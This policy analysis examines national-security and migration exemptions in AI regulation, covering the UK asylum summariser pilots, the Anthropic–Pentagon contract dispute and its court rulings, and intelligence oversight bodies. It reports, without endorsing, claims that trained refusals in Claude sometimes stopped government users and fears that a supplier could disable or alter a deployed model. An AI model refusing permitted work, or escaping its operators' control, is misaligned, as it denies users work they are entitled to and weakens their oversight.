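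The AI Act excludes systems built and used only for national security, but the exclusion doesn't mention models. If a company supplies a model to an intelligence service, the AI Office could argue that the company has placed it on the market, even if the service is its only customer. The company would then owe the usual documentation and, for a very capable model, a risk assessment. The company could reply that the Act must not affect the states' powers over national security, and that supervising the model would reveal what the service can do. No court has decided whether the Act's rules for models apply in this case.

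If the company is right, the Act would not require anyone to test even a highly capable model for large-scale dangers. The gap would be smaller if the company also sold a version of the service's model to the public, because that version would have to comply. But those tests would be a poor guide to a model that the company had altered to obey requests the public version normally refuses.

### Projects at EU agencies and asylum offices

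Statewatch's study of AI in EU security agencies covers several projects:

- eu-LISA: a chatbot for visa applicants, profiling of travellers and AI in a shared system for matching biometric data;
- Europol: machine learning and facial recognition;
- Frontex: AI for use at sea;
- the EU Asylum Agency: automated recognition of asylum applicants' dialects.

The visa chatbot is the most obvious use for a general-purpose model, although a simple chatbot can run on prewritten answers. Most of the other projects are specialised tools. National offices have used such tools too. Germany's asylum office, for example, has had dialect recognition software since 2017. The list is good evidence that the agencies want AI, but it doesn't establish that any of them uses a general-purpose model to judge people.

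A chatbot that only explained how to apply for a visa would probably not be high-risk. eu-LISA would have to make sure applicants knew they were dealing with an AI system, and the EDPS would supervise it. A wrong answer about which documents to submit could still lead to an applicant being refused a visa.

### The British asylum pilots

The United Kingdom already uses language models on asylum cases, although the AI Act does not apply to its government's own asylum work. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two tools that the department tested between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official information about applicants' home countries.

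The Home Office developed the tools with a contractor, Methods Analytics, according to the Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The arrangement therefore resembles the contractor's summariser described above.

| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool / without it | 60 / 15, then 45 / 15 | 50 / 30 |
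| Cases logged with the tool / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Quality of output | 9% of summaries inaccurate or incomplete | Enough information and references for 82% of queries |
| Survey replies | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time staff otherwise spent reviewing transcripts, a substantial saving if it is real. But staff recorded their own times, and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative. It also reports that 23% of the 26 users who answered its survey, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some users complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, which makes mistakes harder to find.

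The Home Office checked a sample of decisions and found no difference in quality between staff with and without the tools. This is weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because specialists had read every summary and removed the faulty 9% before caseworkers saw any. If nobody did this screening and the error rate stayed the same, 1,000 cases would include about 90 faulty summaries. The tool would save about 383 hours of work across the 1,000 cases.

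The search tool was in full use by July 2025. The summariser followed on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by Norris (2026), a Home Office minister. Asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from caseworkers, he replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding and that regular quality checks cover interviews and decisions. He did not mention specialists screening each summary.

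Caseworkers who read the full transcript carefully should notice most serious omissions, but then it is less clear how the tool saves so much time. It may help them remember a transcript they have already read, as some users said, but it may also lead them to read less of it. In interviews after the pilot, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

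Alsherif and Deen object that applicants aren't told when the Home Office uses AI in their case and can't see or correct the summary. They also report that neither tool is in the government's public register of algorithms and that the Home Office refused to disclose the summariser's prompt, the instructions it gives the model. The Home Office says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality and that they comply with the law, but it hasn't published the assessments, so outsiders can't check this. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, published a legal opinion (not a court ruling) that they are probably unlawful. One reason for concern, quoted by the immigration law site EIN, is that the tools "create new text" for the decision-maker instead of just organising the sources.

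The pilots took place in 2024, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. The Home Office recommended a full evaluation after launch. That evaluation would be much better evidence than the pilots if it counted errors in summaries that nobody had screened.

If a similar tool's summaries counted as neutral, an EU asylum office could introduce it with few duties under the AI Act and without having to tell applicants. The Act would not require anyone to count faulty summaries, which the Home Office did in its pilot.

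## Do laws outside the EU exempt the same uses, and what fills the gap?

Governments outside the EU also exempt national security from their AI rules, but they are less likely to exempt border control. On paper, immigration authorities in Canada and the United States have much the same duties as other government departments.

| Rules | National security | Policing | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded if it is the only purpose | Covered, with several lighter duties | Covered, with a few lighter duties |
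| Council of Europe convention | Countries may leave it out; defence is excluded | Covered | Covered |
| US rules for federal agencies | National security systems excluded | Covered, but agencies can grant waivers | Same as policing |
| UK transparency standard | Exempt | Voluntary for police forces | Covered, but departments may withhold details |
| Canada's directive | Exempt | Covered for administrative decisions | Covered |
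| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Excluded if it is the only purpose | Some biometric uses are high-impact | Not named |

Where an exemption applies, an agency's own policy, an inspector, a court or a supplier's contract may still restrain the authorities. In 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how far a contract can do so.

### The Council of Europe's convention

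The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Article 3 requires each country to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). It exempts national security, defence and most research, but not policing or migration.

The convention's national security exemption is wider than the AI Act's in one respect. The Act excludes a system only if it has no other purpose, whereas the convention exempts activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A government could therefore argue that the convention exempts a program used for both asylum checks and counter-terrorism, although the AI Act would cover it.

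The exemption is narrower in another respect, because a country doesn't have to use it and exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law. The human rights condition adds little, since the countries already have those obligations, but it makes clear that the exemption doesn't permit them to ignore them. The convention excludes defence without any such condition.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security provision as a "blanket exemption". During the negotiations, ECNL (2023) had argued that human rights treaties let a government restrict a right for national security only if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Under that approach, a government would have to justify keeping a surveillance program secret, whereas under the convention it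 only has to show that the program relates to national security.

The convention covers migration in full, but its obligations are modest. Article 8, for example, requires countries to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" and leaves them to decide what is adequate. Even with its relaxed duties for migration, the AI Act would probably protect an asylum seeker more, because it requires much more than the convention.

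### US rules for federal agencies

US agencies follow memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its current memo on the use of AI, M-25-21 from April 2025, does not apply to AI in a "National Security System", as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. US law defines these systems by their function, such as intelligence activities, military command or weapons. Software that scores visa applicants would not normally qualify, though an agency might argue that its screening counts as intelligence work. A companion memo on buying AI also excludes national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

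The memo on use sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing and an impact assessment before use. It lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, but the agency makes the final decision. Agencies can also waive the practices for a particular system, but they must publish their waivers and reasons, as Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes. The AI Act is stricter on waivers, because an agency can't waive the rules for itself. A police force that starts using an uncertified system in an emergency has to ask the market surveillance authority for permission.

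The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says that accountability for AI will follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". An agency that knows its own work may judge risks better than an outsider, but an immigration agency under pressure to increase deportations also has a reason to judge them leniently.

The basic structure predates the Trump administration. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's 2024 memo already required risk assessments and had a waiver process. The memo itself, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also exempted intelligence agencies from some requirements. The exemption has therefore survived a change of government. But the rules are easier to change than a law, and the Trump administration replaced the Biden memo after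 about a year without needing a vote in Congress.

### What the US inventories reveal about immigration enforcement

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems, AI within the intelligence community and some research. Agencies should include any other use they are unsure about. The guidance has no exclusion for police or immigration authorities, so the US public can look up the kind of border tool that the EU will put in the closed section of its register.

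One example is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets officers photograph a person's face and search government records for a match. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, lists it for both the border agency and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Both agencies classified the app as high-impact and reported that it was already in use, but according to ICE's entry, the agency had not yet completed its impact assessment.

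Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document compliance, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so ICE could argue that it had not missed a deadline. But an assessment completed after officers have started scanning people comes too late to prevent a foreseeable harm, such as the arrest of a citizen whom the app misidentifies.

The inventory showed that the assessment was missing, but it could not stop officers from using the app. OMB, which supervises the rules, is part of the same White House that sets immigration policy. In the EU, an independent market surveillance authority will be able to order an agency to stop using a system, though the public may never learn that the agency was using it. A regime with both a public list and an independent supervisor would be stronger than either the US or the EU regime.

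### The UK, Canada and South Korea

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools, including those with a significant influence on decisions about people. It doesn't require departments to show that the tools work. Departments may withhold details on much the same grounds as under freedom of information law, which protects national security, police work and the operation of immigration controls. This is in principle more precise than the EU's closed register, because a department has to consider what harm publication would do. But departments can delay or leave out entries, and campaigners found neither of the Home Office's asylum tools in the UK register.

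Canada exempts national security systems from its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, but the directive applies fully to immigration decisions. Departments must assess a system's impact before using it and publish the result. The immigration department has published its assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications. The software can find routine applicants eligible, but it can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. ETIAS will divide the work similarly, but the EU will disclose much less about its screening rules. Canada's example weakens the argument that border authorities can't work under ordinary transparency rules, although a tool that looks for smugglers may need more secrecy than one that sorts tourists.

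South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security, much as the EU does. Its list of high-impact uses includes the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations but not migration. A visa-scoring program would count as high-impact only if it fit a more general category, such as decisions by public bodies that affect people's rights. South Korea may therefore cover fewer border tools than the EU, even though it doesn't explicitly exempt them.

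Inspectors who can read secret files can partly make up for an exemption. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can read such files, examined how the border agency used airline data to choose passengers for closer checks. It found that the border agency had not consistently justified its risk indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. Like the ETIAS guidance board, the review agency can recommend changes but can't order them.

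### Two clauses in a military contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship in detail. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

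The Pentagon accepted these limits for some time. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

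Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave practical reasons for keeping them. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough to choose targets, given the harm a mistake could do. It also thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about millions of people, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person.

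The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that work "without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). These were the two uses Anthropic feared, but the government still refused to accept any restrictions (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should make the final decision on them.

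The government had some grounds for concern about that. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time if it needed an exception. A commander might then have had to wait for a company's answer during an attack. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court file said the operation was the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

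Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

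Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave some of them six months to phase the products out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, even outside their military work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department began to remove Claude from its systems.

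### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of the laws. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
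| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have been heard | Before its exclusion | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The evidence for a security threat was thin. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that the company has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, and that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

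The judge also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. She did reject one of Anthropic's constitutional claims. Her ruling limits how the government may punish a company for refusing its terms, but she stressed that the department is free to choose its suppliers, so it doesn't have to accept a company's terms.

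In April the appeals court had already declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion notes that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which have sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and concludes that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed. Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version and the department will need new versions. The company's motives did not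 settle it either, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," the majority wrote, as Bot Mutiny reports.

The two courts agree on more of the facts than their results suggest. Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, but it can train the next one differently, so the Pentagon does depend on the company. But the majority's reading applies too broadly. It would cover nearly every supplier, since any developer that trains a model to refuse some requests restricts what its customers can do. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it, which should catch many unwanted refusals.

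The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage named beside it in the law, and so should not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's words show it had other threats in mind. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA calls the ruling troubling and expects it to create uncertainty for contractors.

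On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing would not necessarily change the outcome.

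### How much can a contract clause do?

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon kept to the two clauses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company can't enforce by technical means. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, Claude's responses, or the risk score that Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each request. If an analyst had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, the company would probably have found out only from a leak, a contractor or the press.

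Unlike a market surveillance authority, a supplier has no official powers over the agency. It can only complain, sue or decline to provide the next version. It also depends on the agency for revenue, so it has a reason not to look too closely at how the agency uses the system. This incentive is not always decisive, since Anthropic gave up a large customer over its terms, but few companies would want to do the same after seeing the result.

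A government can usually find another supplier. If a rival's model can do the same work, one company's refusal protects the public only until the government switches supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal message that later reached the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to as "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor just after his own company had lost the Pentagon as a customer.

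Because of the refusal, the Pentagon had to say publicly that it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and two courts examined how it had treated a supplier. Without the two clauses, the public would probably have heard much less about either question. But a spokesman's statement doesn't bind the department, and neither court had to decide whether the two uses should be legal.

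The surveillance clause would also not have protected most people in EU or American border systems, because it covers only Americans. It would not have applied to a foreign traveller whom an intelligence agency profiled with Claude, for example. A company chooses which harms its terms cover, and it has little commercial reason to consider a visa applicant in another country.

On 5 June 2026, while the court cases were under way, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Under the memo, companies may not disable models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026), and they need approval before altering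 one, according to *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* (Chen, 2026).

These rules address a reasonable fear, since a supplier that could switch off a model during a battle would hold enormous power. But they also mean that a company that finds a dangerous fault in a deployed model will need permission to fix it.

The memorandum has safeguards too. IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) quotes its requirement that AI systems be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that accountability follow the constitutional chain of command. The memorandum also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Such internal rules can be strict, and officers who break them can lose their careers. But the same chain of command writes, applies and can change the rules, so they offer little protection against a decision made at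 the top.

### Should a company set limits for an elected government?

The strongest objection to Anthropic's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. MeriTalk reports that after the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

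Anthropic replied that it had never tried to direct particular operations and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It presented its two restrictions as a judgement about what its own product could safely do. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The objection is persuasive against a company that wants to approve individual operations, and Anthropic came uncomfortably close to that when it suggested that the Pentagon call it for exceptions. The objection is much weaker against a company that states in advance what it will not sell, because a government that dislikes those terms can buy elsewhere, and democracy doesn't require every business to accept every public contract. The surveillance clause is harder to defend as a product warning, because Anthropic based it partly on a political judgement, correct or not, that the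 law had not kept up with AI.

The argument for leaving the choice to suppliers also depends on competition. If only one company could build a model good enough for a certain military task, its terms would work almost like legislation. If several could, the contract would probably go to the company with the most permissive terms, so the terms would not restrict the military. The public would not have decided in either case. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting mass surveillance with AI, whoever supplies the model. Until it does, "all lawful uses" includes uses that existing law doesn't prohibit because lawmakers didn't foresee them.

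The news report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) says that the fight could not take this form in Europe. That may be true as far as the American supply-chain laws are concerned. But the AI Act excludes military uses, so it would not decide whether a European army may use a model to choose targets. A company and a defence ministry in the EU could have the same disagreement, and their contract and national law would have to resolve it.

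### What outside evaluators can see

AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each for a limited set of tasks.

This access is unlikely to show evaluators what the Pentagon does with Claude. Anthropic's employees can't read the department's requests or reach the deployed models, so an outsider with the same access can't either. At most, evaluators could examine a government model before Anthropic delivers it, and for classified work they would probably need a security clearance. They might find that the model complies with requests the public version refuses, but they couldn't learn whether anyone makes such requests.

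Other arrangements might allow more scrutiny. A company that runs a model for a government on the company's own servers may keep records of how officials use it, and evaluators could ask to see them. An inspector looking for misuse of Claude Gov could start with the risk scores, but the government would have to provide them because Anthropic can't read them.

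## Does an exemption predict a failure of oversight?

Suppose a police force skips the two-person check on a face match, as the AI Act may allow, and arrests the wrong man. The exemption may not be the cause, because the force's own rules may have required a second check anyway, or the picture may have been so blurred that a second officer would have made the same mistake.

An exemption therefore predicts a gap in oversight only under three conditions:

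- the exemption covers the use;
- no other law or body does the work of the missing duty;
- the missing duty would have caught the fault.

### Five cases

The AI Act's exemptions did not cause any of the failures in the border cases. iBorderCtrl, the airline passenger checks, the Dutch visa scores and the surveillance of the Greek camps all began before the Act existed, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took place under American law. But the cases can show whether an exemption would matter for a similar system introduced under the Act. The table assumes that each European system would count as high-risk AI.

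| Case | What a security exemption takes away | What else controlled the system | Would the missing duty have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBorderCtrl | A public register entry | Access-to-documents law, in part | Hardly, because the developers had already published their accuracy figure |
| Passenger checks | A public register entry | The Court of Justice, which limited the checks | Hardly, because registration doesn't stop software from confusing people with similar names |
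| Greek camps | A public register entry | The data protection authority, which fined the ministry | Hardly, because the ministry's fault was a poor risk assessment |
| Dutch visa scores | A public register entry | A data protection officer who could only advise | Probably, because the public knew nothing of the scores for eight years |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | The US rules for high-impact AI | A contract that the supplier could not enforce by technical means | Unknown, because there is no public evidence of misuse |

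Only the Dutch visa scores fit all three conditions reasonably well. A public register would probably have revealed them long before journalists did, but the AI Act will put such programs in the closed section. Even this case is doubtful, because a simple score may not count as AI, and the ministry would then not have to register it at all.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an exemption covers a system, because they don't know whether the system uses AI. Vavoula (2024), in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the "Human over the Loop"*, notes that none of the laws on the EU's border databases mentions AI. Frontex has insisted that the ETIAS risk assessment uses filtering queries and no AI. Yet the AI Act gives the databases' AI components extra time to comply, and the Commission's 2021 proposal would have excluded the databases from the Act, which Vavoula takes as a hint that they will rely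 on AI.

The planned repository for border statistics would be a better test than any past case, because Vavoula, writing on Verfassungsblog, warns that its AI tools may have no supervisor until the end of 2030. Complying with the AI Act's duties on data quality could reveal a fault there, such as missing exit records that make a nationality look risky. Nobody has found such a fault yet. If auditors find one before 2031 and nobody was responsible for catching it, the exemption will have predicted a failure of oversight.

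### Failures where no security exemption applied

Some of the worst failures of automated government in Europe happened in welfare offices, which have no security exemption. The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay childcare benefits, which drove many into debt. From 2013, officials used a self-learning program to help choose which applications to check, and the program counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor.

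Data protection law applied throughout, but the Dutch data protection authority did not declare this use of nationality unlawful until 2020. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also accepted that parents could lose the whole benefit over a small paperwork error. The program was only part of the problem, since the harsh repayment rule would have ruined families however they were selected.

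A Dutch court did stop another welfare tool, SyRI, which combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model, partly because people might adapt their behaviour to it. Authorities give much the same reason for keeping the ETIAS screening rules secret. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because outsiders could not check how the system worked, and the government did not appeal.

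Secrecy and weak checks are therefore common in ordinary administration, and a border system that fails may fail for ordinary reasons. But comparing the number of known scandals in each field would be misleading, because we should expect to hear of fewer failures in exempt fields even if just as many occur. The Dutch parents could vote, and they could take their letters to journalists and members of parliament. A refused visa applicant abroad has much less chance of being heard, and an intelligence service's failures are secret by default. A fair comparison requires someone with access to the exempt agencies' internal workings.

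### What inspectors find inside the secret services

Such inspectors exist in national security, which the AI Act excludes altogether. The Netherlands has two intelligence services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. Before they hack a device or tap a phone, they need a minister's permission and then the approval of the TIB, a committee of two members with judicial experience and one technical expert. If the committee refuses, the service may not go ahead.

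In 2025, the TIB reviewed 4,615 requests and judged 206 of them, or 4.5%, unlawful. More than half of these failed at least partly because the intrusion was out of proportion to its purpose. The services revised nearly 70% of the 206 requests, for example by targeting fewer people, and the TIB then approved them. About 60 stayed blocked. A little over a quarter of the refusals of AIVD requests came from carelessness, such as missing information, so not every refusal prevented a serious wrong.

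A separate body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do once they have permission. It has direct access to their computer systems and can question staff under oath, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*. Some of its decisions are binding. In *Beslissing klacht Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD* (2022), a ruling on a complaint by a digital rights group, it ordered the services to destroy large collections of data. The services had kept five such datasets beyond the legal limit of 18 months, including information they knew would never be relevant, according to DutchNews' *Security services ordered to destroy bulk data gleaned in hacks* (2022). They blocked access to the data the same day and had to destroy them within three months, according to EDRi's *Good news* (2022).

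The CTIVD found the problem again in another investigation of bulk data, completed in June 2026 and reported in its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026). According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD and MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026), the CTIVD found that too many people had access to too much data, and that the services kept data too long and used it for purposes that were not allowed. In the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), ministers accepted most of the recommendations in whole or in part. The CTIVD is evidently good at finding faults, but it has not been able to stop the services from repeating them.

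Ministers can also disagree with the overseer. The CTIVD judged some of the services' cybersecurity partnerships with private companies unlawful because they lacked a proper legal basis. The ministers maintained that existing law was sufficient, so in February 2025 the CTIVD took its concerns to parliament.

In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records only 13 refusals that year, including nine of about 6,100 applications from intelligence agencies and police to intercept communications or hack devices. That is a far smaller share than the TIB rejected. British applications may be better, or the judges may be more lenient. The count also leaves out applications that agencies improved after judges asked for clarification,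 as happened in some of the 93 cases where they did so.

IPCO can also demand documents. After an inspection in 2023, the Foreign Office refused to show it assessments that officials had relied on for some overseas operations. No public authority had refused it a document before. The commissioner, Brian Leveson, made a formal demand, and a new foreign secretary released the documents in September 2024.

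Inspectors still depend on the people they inspect to tell the truth. An officer of MI5, the British domestic security service, told a BBC journalist that a man known as Agent X was an informant. MI5 then maintained in sworn testimony that it had neither confirmed nor denied this (ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). IPCO's inspectors had worked out what happened, but when they sent MI5 a draft of their report in February 2023, MI5 "robustly asserted" that they were wrong (IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*). The final version no longer contradicted MI5's false evidence (BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*).

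In July 2026, an official investigation found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct. Leveson commented in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) that such failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight". Automatic logs from an AI system could make a false account harder to sustain, provided inspectors can read them without asking the agency first.

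Lawmakers created these bodies to judge whether an intrusion is lawful, not whether software works. The CTIVD does not assess how effective the services' work is. It could still examine a faulty program, because Dutch law requires the services to use trustworthy models. But it has only begun to look at AI. In September 2025 it announced a study of which AI tools the services use and what risks those tools create for citizens. IPCO drew up criteria in 2024 for recognising AI in the agencies it inspects, and now uses them during inspections.

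The size of an exemption is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight remains. The AI Act excludes national security entirely, yet in these two countries independent reviewers approve many intrusions in advance and inspect the rest. Migration authorities have far smaller exemptions, but no comparable committee had to approve the Dutch visa scores before the ministry used them. But both countries have well-developed inspectorates, which makes them a favourable sample.

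### Do exemptions spread?

The test treats each use separately, but critics of security exemptions worry more that tools and data will gradually be extended from people with few rights to everyone else.

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues in *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024) that governments use borders as a testing ground because migrants have little power to object. One of Molnar's examples is the robot dog, which the US Department of Homeland Security said in early 2022 it was testing for border patrols and New York's police presented in 2023. But the New York police had already tried one and dropped it in 2021 after a public outcry, so the border was not the first place it was tested. The example is better evidence that migrants have less power to object than that governments test technology on them first.

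The evidence is stronger for data. The EU set up Eurodac, its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, to decide which country should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 law opened it to police searches. Since 2019, the EU has been linking its border, visa, asylum and police databases. Vavoula describes a shared service that will hold biometric templates (numerical summaries of faces and fingerprints) from all of them except ETIAS, which collects no biometrics. One official aim is to make police access easier. However, lawmakers approved each of these steps openly and did not need an exemption from an AI law.

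Authorities can also change how they describe a purpose. The Slovenian campaigners writing for EDRi fear that police will cite national security to watch protests with AI. The TIB's figures give some evidence of how the boundary between national security and policing works in practice. A disproportionate number of the AIVD's requests that stayed blocked concerned threats to national security from criminal networks, which would normally be a matter for the police. The committee may have refused them for other reasons, such as the use of intrusive powers against people who were not suspects. Still, an intelligence service was moving towards police work, and the TIB, an independent body, repeatedly refused its requests.

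Statewatch argues more generally that giving an agency new powers, staff and technical systems creates path dependency, making some later policies more likely and the alternatives harder to choose. The Dutch intelligence law may be an example. A temporary act that took effect in July 2024 relaxed several checks on the services, for instance by ending the TIB's review of automated analysis of one type of bulk data. The act is now the model for the services' new permanent law, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing for the Dutch parliament.

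Lawmakers replaced some of the lost reviews with binding oversight by the CTIVD, but that oversight did not always start in time. Under the temporary act, the head of a service can approve the exploratory stage of certain hacking operations without asking the TIB. The CTIVD's binding oversight of that stage began only in October 2025, fifteen months after the act took effect, although its ordinary supervision of hacking continued in the meantime.

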